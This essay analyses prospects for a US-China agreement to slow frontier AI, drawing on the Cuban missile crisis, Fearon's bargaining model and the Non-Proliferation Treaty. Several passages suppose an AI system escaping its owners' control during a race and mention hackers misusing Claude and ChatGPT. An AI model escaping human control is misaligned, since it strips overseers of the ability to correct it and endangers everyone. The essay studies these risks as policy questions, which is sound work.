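Judgement mattered too. Kennedy chose the option that left the most room to retreat, and he let an attack on his own aircraft go unanswered. Both leaders were willing to trade. But the record doesn't show how often such decisions would be enough to avoid war. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war at one in three, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at one in a hundred. At Kennedy's odds, the chance of getting through three such crises without a war would be about 30%. Even at Bundy's odds, nobody should plan to reach an AI agreement through a crisis if they have time to do it another way. The terms of the settlement are a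 better guide, because governments could make a similar exchange without a military confrontation.

### What each government could ask for and give

Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, which was easy to state and, once Khrushchev agreed, to carry out. An American president would have to ask Chinese developers to limit how fast they improve their most capable systems, which is an activity rather than an object that can be shipped home. American negotiators would probably ask for more. Amodei also wants Washington to crack down on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

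China would bring its own demands to talks on an AI deal. Xi's main demand at his November meeting with Trump in Shenzhen was about Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Americans wanted China to buy more farm goods, ease its limits on rare-earth minerals and release two detained Americans. The 1962 deal was narrower. Kennedy's advisers first suspected that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba to gain something in Berlin, but Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. If he had, a settlement in six days would have been much less likely.

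Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would keep AI talks separate from the rest of the economic contest for a similar reason. She wants each side to learn what the other fears and how it is handling those fears, and she argues that existential risks must not become bargaining chips. But negotiators who separate AI from trade also give up most of what they could offer in exchange for restraint.

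The counterpart of the American pledge not to invade Cuba might be a promise not to undermine China's political system. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that the United States try to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the government's authority. If Chinese leaders fear that an American superintelligence could be used against them, such a promise would address that fear directly, as the pledge addressed Cuba's fear of another invasion after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But it would be harder to believe, because a laboratory might develop the means of destabilising a government without visible preparation, whereas Cuba and its allies could watch for an invasion fleet.

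Access to American chips looks like the closest match for the Jupiter missiles, but the United States has already sold some of that access. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls this a pay-to-play scheme and says China would reportedly limit purchases of some of the chips. Khrushchev badly wanted the Jupiters gone, though they hardly affected the military balance. Chinese officials are less eager for American chips than Chinese companies, which have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s.

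AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a more measured concession. The United States would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own chips, to keep a fixed advantage in compute. This rule would be predictable, which is useful in a bargain, but it would also make it US policy to keep China in second place.

American restraint may be the most important concession. If leading American companies slowed down, China would be safer from both an accident and a sudden American advantage. The United States could also gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defends such measures on the grounds that a rival frightened enough to start a preventive war would be extremely dangerous to the United States. The Center for American Progress holds that the two governments need a shared interest in pacing AI development rather than trust in each other.

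A concession on AI would be hard to keep secret. Nine men knew about Kennedy's decision on the Jupiters, and the missiles belonged to the armed forces. By contrast, export rules appear in public documents, and thousands of employees would notice a slowdown. A president could more easily relax enforcement without announcing it. Something like this happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it, and put off restrictions on the firm for months. Leaks exposed the delay in November, and the department imposed the restrictions that month. A foreign government that had made concessions in return for such leniency would have lost it.

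The two leaders can still leave things out of their public statements. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese statement did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the trade truce. Such omissions could protect an understanding for a few months, about as long as Kennedy needed to remove the Jupiters.

### Goldstein and Salib's threat to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib assume that China will refuse a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with throttling, which means restricting its access to what AI development requires, and to trade that threat for a mutual slowdown. In 2025 they had argued that the race was misguided, and in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) they proposed that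 the two countries back a single laboratory.

The threat would make refusing a deal worse for China. Without a deal, American companies would continue at full speed while Chinese developers ran short of compute, so China would fall further behind. With a deal, both countries would slow down and China would avoid the limits on its compute. Export controls resemble the quarantine, which also restricted the thing in dispute. They share its weakness in that they can limit how many chips China adds but cannot stop its laboratories from using the ones they have.

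*Recursive Self-Denial* gives an idea of how much pressure the United States could apply. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under a permissive policy, the American advantage would peak at seven to one in 2027. Strict enforcement, with the H200 licences withdrawn and smuggling and unregulated renting shut down, would raise it to twelve to one that year. The advantage in 2030 depends mainly on China's own chip factories.

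| American policy | Advantage in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows quickly, a throttle in 2030 would raise the ratio only from three to five, so the threat is more dependable in the next year or two than later. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, which would weaken the threat further.

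Compute is also an imperfect measure of how a throttle would affect Chinese AI. The controls introduced since 2022 have raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), but the developers adapted. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. By one measure in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 2.7%. A much larger gap in compute might matter more once AI systems do most of the research, since each automated researcher needs chips to run on. But this is a forecast, and Chinese leaders may not share it.

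For the threat to succeed, Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would tighten controls after a refusal and relax them after a deal. Schelling stressed that the second belief is essential, because a rival who expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. Kennedy lifted the quarantine after the Soviets removed their weapons. American chip policy gives Beijing little reason to believe either. Washington opened up chip sales in December 2025. In November 2026 it closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, and the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi.

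Supporters of chip controls also disagree about their purpose. Some, like Amodei, would keep the controls during a slowdown. Rhodium Group explains their reasoning that if the United States is to slow down its own companies, it must hold China back at the same time. But Goldstein and Salib need controls that a president is willing to give up. A government could keep some controls and offer to lift others, but it would have to decide which before it made the threat, and Congress would have to let it keep that offer.

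Throttling also involves some brinkmanship. If China refuses and the United States races ahead as threatened, the chance of losing control of an AI system rises for everyone. People who doubt that danger will see only commercial pressure on China, but supporters of throttling who take the danger seriously are proposing to increase a risk to both countries in order to reduce it later. They should want to know how long the standoff might last.

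### Why Beijing might refuse

Chinese commentators already describe American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected such views for the state-run *Global Times* in the week of Amodei's September essay. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no American company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it continues. The newspaper chooses its experts, so they are better evidence of the official line than of private opinion in Beijing. Still, a public threat to throttle China would seem to confirm what they say, and Xi would find it harder to accept even good terms.

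Pressure can also make a rival take bigger risks. In September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned Khrushchev against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. The secret deployment was already under way, and Morgan recounts that Khrushchev responded by adding more short-range nuclear warheads. Morgan connects this with prospect theory, the finding that people gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A Chinese government that saw a throttle as the loss of its future might spend heavily on a secret programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China is not racing to superintelligence now but would feel compelled to if it came to believe there was a race.

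China can push back too. It has vowed to retaliate against chip curbs, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters (republished by AsiaOne) that China has learned to carry out its promises in stages. This keeps some leverage in reserve in case Washington gets tougher. This approach would suit an agreement that exchanges small steps over a long period better than one that has to stop a dangerous training run within days.

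Some American sceptics expect a refusal for another reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends narrow talks with heavy pressure, because its author, a former State Department specialist in arms control with Russia, doubts that China is willing to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. On that view, throttling is worth doing even if it brings no deal. If officials in Washington agree, Beijing would be right to suspect that the offer to stop is not serious.

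The missile crisis may not appeal to Chinese officials as a precedent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the crisis to build up to nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

So far the two governments have agreed only on smaller measures. In September they decided to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither measure slows development. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026),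 Charlie Campbell expected as much, writing that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible but a sweeping slowdown was unlikely. The measures also don't test Goldstein and Salib's idea, because Washington has not publicly offered to relax its chip controls in return for slower AI development.

If it did, the form of the limit would matter a lot to China. Under a speed limit that let both countries improve at the same rate, the American lead would last as long as the agreement did. Under a common ceiling, American companies would stop at a certain level of capability and Chinese companies could catch up. Only the ceiling meets the condition that Goldstein and Salib think China will insist on. If Wildeford is right about how long catching up would take, the United States would have to give up roughly a year's progress and its lead.

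## Why rivals fail to agree: a bargaining model of an AI lead

Even when two rivals' aims conflict as sharply as those of the United States and China, there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in 1995, and why rivals so often fail to reach such an agreement. His model was of war, but it also fits two governments that could either limit AI together or race each other to superintelligence.

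### Why a deal should exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, measured on the same scale as the prize. A expects *p* − *a* from a fight, so it accepts any share at least that large. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it will concede any share up to *p* + *b*.

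Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and the harm from fighting would be 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.) A needs at least 0.4, and B would concede up to 0.7, so both prefer any split between those figures to a fight. The range is 0.3 wide, the sum of the two harms. If A were somewhat stronger, the range would move in its favour but would not shrink.

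Fearon concluded that a leader's hope of gaining from a war doesn't explain the war. The two sides could have agreed on something close to the expected result and avoided the losses of fighting, so a good explanation has to show why they didn't.

Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. This looks doubtful for superintelligence, because two states can't both be first to build it. But they could divide much of what would come from it, and one could compensate the other with something else. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that Mafia families avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the prize can't be split, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, and the difficulty is getting them to keep to one.

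### A race that could ruin both sides

An unrestrained AI race might leave nothing to divide, for instance if one side lost control of a superintelligent system. If such a race replaces the fight in the model, and *r* is the probability that it destroys the prize for both sides, A's expected result falls to (1 − *r*)*p* − *a* and B's to (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) − *b*. This danger widens the range of acceptable deals by *r*, to *a* + *b* + *r*.

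The table keeps the earlier numbers and sets *r* at 0.2.

| Who believes in the danger | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both sides | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Only A | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Only B | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

If only one side believes in the danger, the bargaining range is narrower than if both did, but it still exists. The sceptic can also expect better terms, because the side that fears the race will settle for less. A frightened government therefore has a reason to hide its fear. When Beijing or Trump dismisses calls for a slowdown, outsiders can't easily tell whether the dismissal is sincere or a bargaining position.

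### What each side hides

Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle to a deal than scepticism about the danger. Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 50%. With the original costs and no risk of ruin, A demands at least 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so they can't agree. If both believed there was a 20% risk of ruin, a deal would be possible again, because A would accept as little as 0.52 and B would concede up to 0.70.

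Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning a fight. If they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, which he calls private information. They could avoid a damaging fight by sharing it, but each has a reason to bluff to get better terms.

They may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Russian leadership was almost certain it would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew far more about Russia's weaknesses in the region than Russia knew about Japan's army. If the Japanese had announced how good their army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it. An AI company with a secret breakthrough would face a similar problem, because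 the most convincing proof might give the method away.

Talk alone doesn't help much. If B could get better terms by claiming to be tough, it would do so whether or not it was tough, so A would learn nothing from the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and gave the warning little weight. To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as halting a valuable training run and losing the revenue, or admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

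Better information does not always produce a deal, though. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims in 1939 and less willing to satisfy them. Days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler. American and Chinese officials might similarly learn enough about each other's AI programmes to decide they would rather race.

### How far ahead the United States is

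The two governments would have to bargain over a lead that nobody can measure well. Wildeford estimates that the lead is six months now, and that China would take 10 to 14 months to catch up if American companies stopped. Both estimates refer to the capabilities of the best models.

In compute, however, China appears to be catching up from very far behind. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gaps puts Nvidia's output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

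These figures compare two manufacturers, but Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and rent computing power abroad. Rhodium Group's ratio for the compute available to each country is therefore much smaller, at most seven to one under a permissive policy. The ratio between the largest single sites falls in between. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

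The American lead in computing power depends partly on Washington's export policy, which could change it quickly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. But if the United States exported three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

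Counting chips would still not show who is ahead. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that a country may control data centres abroad, that outsiders struggle to see what a chip is doing, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute without better records of who the customers are. The article offers only the hope that the government has a credible secret estimate.

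People with a stake in how large the lead appears may also misrepresent it. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were playing down their chances in the race. The shortage of chips gave them good reason, but companies that want American officials to worry less also benefit from seeming further behind. American companies that want lighter regulation have the opposite motive and may overstate how close China is.

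### A deal that changes who is stronger

Even two governments that knew everything about each other could fail to agree because of a commitment problem. This arises when a deal that both sides prefer today fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. A's chance of winning a fight is 0.8 now but will fall to 0.2. Fighting would cost A 0.2 at either time, and a fight now would settle who gets both prizes. If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 of each prize, less the cost:

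2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4

If A doesn't fight, the most B can give it now is the whole first prize, worth 1.0. When the second prize comes up, B is much stronger, and A could expect only 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 from a fight, so B has no reason to offer it anything. The most A can count on from peace is 1.0, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so A fights.

If A's chance falls only to 0.7, A could still expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from a later fight, so B would have to offer it that much. Peace is then worth 1.5 to A, and A accepts. A would accept peace if its later chance were above 0.6 and reject it if that chance were below 0.6.

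In the first case both sides would gain if B could commit itself to a deal. If fighting reduces B's payoff by 0.1, B can expect 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting now. If B instead gave A the first prize and half of the second, A would get 1.5 and B would get 0.5, which is better for both than fighting. But once B is strong it would want to keep the whole second prize, and A knows this. Fearon stresses that A may fight even if it expects no later attack, because it dreads the peace it would have to accept. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger.

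Wildeford's estimate gives a rough idea of which side of the turning point an AI deal would fall on. Suppose the United States has a 0.8 chance of winning a race today, and that a long enough pause would let China draw level, reducing the American chance to 0.5. Because 0.5 is below the turning point, the United States would do better to race on these numbers. A three-month pause is shorter than the 10 to 14 months China needs to draw level. If the American chance fell in proportion to the length of the pause, it would drop only to between 0.71 and 0.74, and a deal would survive. A short interim deal is therefore easier to accept than the long pause it might lead to.

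This probably overstates what the United States would lose from a long pause. China might match American models but would still have far less compute, so American companies could pull ahead again once the pause ended. Chinese leaders can see this too, and they face their own commitment problem because they would have to trust a stronger rival not to resume the race at a moment that suited it.

One premise of *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. China could therefore see itself as the declining side if there is no deal, while the United States could see itself that way if it signs one. Brundage adds that the strategic position could change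 within weeks or months, which would leave little time to adjust any bargain.

Powell found that several kinds of commitment problem share a condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In his version of the model, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides care enough about the future, a shift of more than 25 percentage points causes a breakdown. When power shifts slowly, the two sides have time to adjust the terms, but a laboratory that reached recursive self-improvement could shift it too suddenly for that.

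### What a crisis or an inspector could fix

Crisis bargaining helps reveal private information about resolve. Leaders take steps that a bluffer would avoid, and each learns how much the other will risk. A crisis can also push them to choose one of the many splits that both would accept. Kennedy's quarantine and invasion preparations did some of this in 1962. But, as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship, leaders must accept a real chance of war to get that information.

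The 1962 settlement also did not require either side to accept a large loss of power. It roughly restored the earlier balance, since the Jupiters had little military value. An AI deal that let China catch up would require the United States to accept such a loss.

In the model, verification helps by reducing the advantage of secretly cheating first. Suppose the costs are still 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, with no risk of ruin, and A would win with probability 0.8 if it secretly broke the agreement first, but only 0.4 if B did. The difference of 0.4 exceeds the combined costs of 0.3, so no split would stop both sides from cheating. If early detection changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.5, the difference would be only 0.2, and some splits would work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make an unapproved training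 run extremely difficult to hide. That would help a great deal if each government mainly fears that the other will secretly race ahead.

Inspectors can't stop a country that has caught up from openly asking for better terms, or one with more chips from announcing that it will leave the agreement. Neither crisis bargaining nor verification, on its own, solves the problem created by a large shift in power.

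The remedies have to make the shift in power smaller or slower. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rivals have less reason to attack. In nineteenth-century Europe, a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. Goldstein and Salib propose a modern version, a jointly backed laboratory, so that neither country would have to fear that the other alone would own the result. But each would have to trust the other not to take what it learned there and continue on its own.

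Small steps could help as well. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the recipient stronger and leads to further demands, yet the two sides never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. This favours deals in which the United States and China exchange limited concessions, check them and then negotiate again. Such deals would not help if one more step could set off a runaway advance.

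### Would either side choose to race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, the paper argues, China would have strong reasons to steal the American work or attack it before it was finished. The United States would lose its lead if spies could get in and risk war if they couldn't. It could avoid this dilemma only if China failed to see what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it might win, which would mean a dangerously close race.

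A country that won the AI race might lose control of its system, because a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the result. Even a system that obeyed its owners could put so much power in a few hands that American democracy would not survive.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the view that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets nothing. (Their printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

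With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. This supports their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result assumes that racing is almost as bad as losing. If a mutual race were worth 8 and racing alone 9, a state would have to be about 89% sure that its rival would hold back. Someone who thinks developers can probably control superintelligence will therefore want much stronger proof that China has stopped.

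Another of their examples shows how a cautious government could still choose to race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. Verification that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

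Katzke and Futerman's case is strongest when both governments believe the danger is large. In the two-period example, a race with more than a one-in-four chance of destroying everything would be worth less to A than the 1.0 it could get in peace, so A would hold back even though it expected to become much weaker. The shared danger could solve a commitment problem that inspectors can't. That solution might not last, because supporters of a pause want to use the time to make superintelligence safer, and if they succeed, racing becomes more tempting again.

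Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether there is a race at all. They observe that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China isn't visibly trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes almost all claims that China is racing to superintelligence to people and organisations associated with the United States, some of them sincere and others perhaps exaggerating for commercial reasons. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work.

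If China isn't racing to build superintelligence, it would lose less from a limit on frontier AI than American negotiators assume, and might accept one in return for modest concessions. The United States would also have less reason to wait for an agreement before slowing down. *America First* asks whether it could slow down alone, since the case for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake it. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence may not fear losing control of it, so it would have one less reason to make concessions for a deal. China's public statements are also weak evidence that it isn't racing, because a country racing in secret would deny it too.

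Fearon has since written about AI, and he doubts it would shift power as far as many people fear. As Rendall and his co-authors summarise his view, nuclear-armed states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. China could then fall well behind in AI without being at America's mercy, and the United States would give up less security by pausing. Rendall and his co-authors are less reassured, because a state that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might still be quick to use it in a crisis.

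Another weakness of the model is that it treats each country as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a ruling faction may reject a deal that would benefit its country if fighting makes the faction more likely to stay in power. A president who had staked his reputation on winning the AI race, or a company about to sell shares on the strength of its lead, could have similar reasons to refuse. *War Is in the Error Term* cautions that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. The same caution applies to any forecast of whether Washington and Beijing will agree.

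## Who the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds, and whether a pause could copy it

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT while each was still building nuclear weapons to use against the other. They could agree on the treaty because it restrained other states and set no limit on their own weapons. A pause in AI would have to restrain the two countries leading in AI.

### How the treaty was made

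The idea for the treaty came from Ireland, a small neutral country. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised it at the United Nations in 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the "Irish resolution". It called for an agreement under which the nuclear powers would not give other states nuclear weapons or the information needed to make them, and those states would not make or acquire the weapons.

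Progress on a treaty was slow until China tested a bomb in October 1964. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft. They disagreed mainly over West Germany. The Americans were considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, and the Soviets feared that this would give the West Germans some control over nuclear weapons. The Americans dropped the plan in 1966, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank.

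Governments without nuclear weapons then won several changes. Mexico and others got a binding article on disarmament, which the superpowers had mentioned only in the preamble. Italy objected to a treaty with no end date, and the superpowers accepted a term of 25 years. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states ratified it.

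The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified, while India, which first tested in 1974, did not. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarming. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, noted in *Asterisk* magazine in 2023 that this promise has no timetable. He also noted that the right to peaceful technology can cover enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, so a state can obey the rules and still come very close to having a weapon.

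### A cartel of two

The nuclear powers gave up little in this exchange, so it is hard to see why so many other states accepted it. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty was collusion between the superpowers. Both wanted few nuclear states, but each could gain by letting its own allies have the bomb, so each held its allies back as long as the other did the same.

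An example with illustrative numbers shows how such an arrangement could last. Suppose that each year both superpowers decide whether to restrain their allies. If both do, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. In any single year, a superpower does better by letting an ally arm, whatever the other does. But if one breach ends the cooperation for good, the superpower that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint is then worthwhile for a government that values next year at least half as much as this year. If a breach went unnoticed for a second year, that threshold would rise from 50% to about 71%. Early detection makes restraint easier to sustain, so the superpowers had their own reasons to want inspectors in other countries.

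The record fits this account fairly well. Robichaud also describes a "tacit partnership", in which the United States protected allies that went without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its Warsaw Pact allies. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. But it tolerated Israel's arsenal, and in the 1980s it accepted Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The collusion account also understates the role of small states. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, partly so that neighbours would not have to arm against one another.

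### How far it slowed the spread

In March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had just given him a secret forecast of eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India and South Africa got it later, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

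The treaty does not explain the whole difference between the 25 nuclear-armed countries forecast and the nine that exist. The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. Many governments that could have built one decided it wasn't worth it, and some might have decided the same without a treaty.

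Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China refused to join, as did several states with active weapons programmes. Controls tightened after India's test, when exporting countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods they would sell only under safeguards. Membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975. American security guarantees and the threat of sanctions also discouraged countries from building a bomb, and Robichaud thinks the growing norm against acquiring one may have mattered most. These influences reinforced one another, so nobody can say how much the treaty achieved alone. It probably did most for governments willing to go without the bomb if their neighbours did too.

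Robichaud finds this somewhat encouraging for AI, since rules that start out weak can become stronger. But he counts three decades between the treaty and a tougher inspection system, and AI is moving much faster. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that in July the leading open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

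### What a pause would ask of the leaders

The NPT did not stop the superpowers' arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew roughly fourfold between the signing and the mid-1980s, and at the end of the Cold War the two countries still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The five recognised powers can still expand their arsenals. According to Perry World House, President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal. China is expanding its arsenal too.

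An AI agreement that copied the treaty exactly would let the United States and China keep developing their most advanced systems while they stopped everyone else from doing so. It would do nothing to prevent recursive self-improvement in an American or Chinese laboratory, which supporters of a pause fear most.

The superpowers limited their own arsenals through separate agreements, from the first strategic arms accords of 1972 to New START. These agreements are a closer precedent than the treaty for a pause between Washington and Beijing, but not an encouraging one at present. Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild that approach with three nuclear "peers" and unresolved disputes in several regions.

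A pause might still need something like the NPT alongside it. If American and Chinese companies stopped, developers elsewhere could catch up and eventually overtake them. According to the article *MAD problem*, the two countries hold 90% of the world's frontier computing power, so outsiders could not catch up quickly by training their own models. They could do so faster by copying a model that one of the leaders had published or failed to protect. A treaty that kept dangerous models from spreading would make a pause safer for the countries observing it.

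### Mallaby's AI equivalent

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, proposes a treaty to stop dangerous AI from spreading. In the summer of 2026 he called in *Foreign Affairs* for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. In September he pressed for early regulation in a Chatham House interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026).

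Mallaby explained his reasoning in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma*. He thinks parity and deterrence can prevent an AI-powered war between the United States and China, as they did between the Cold War superpowers. He is more worried about criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and complains that officials in Washington think only about staying ahead of China. In June he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States. He expects a Chinese company to build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and then publish its weights.

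Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer can't switch it off. Mallaby contrasts this with a cyberattack in Mexico by hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI ran those models on their own systems, so they could cut the attackers off.

Mallaby's bargain follows the NPT closely. He set it out in an earlier episode, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*. Any country that wanted AI could have it, provided it did not release dangerous open models. Washington and Beijing could impose these terms because almost everyone else depends on their chips and data centres. He would loosen American chip controls somewhat to get China's agreement. To win over other countries, he would let them operate their own kill switches if they had a responsible AI safety institute.

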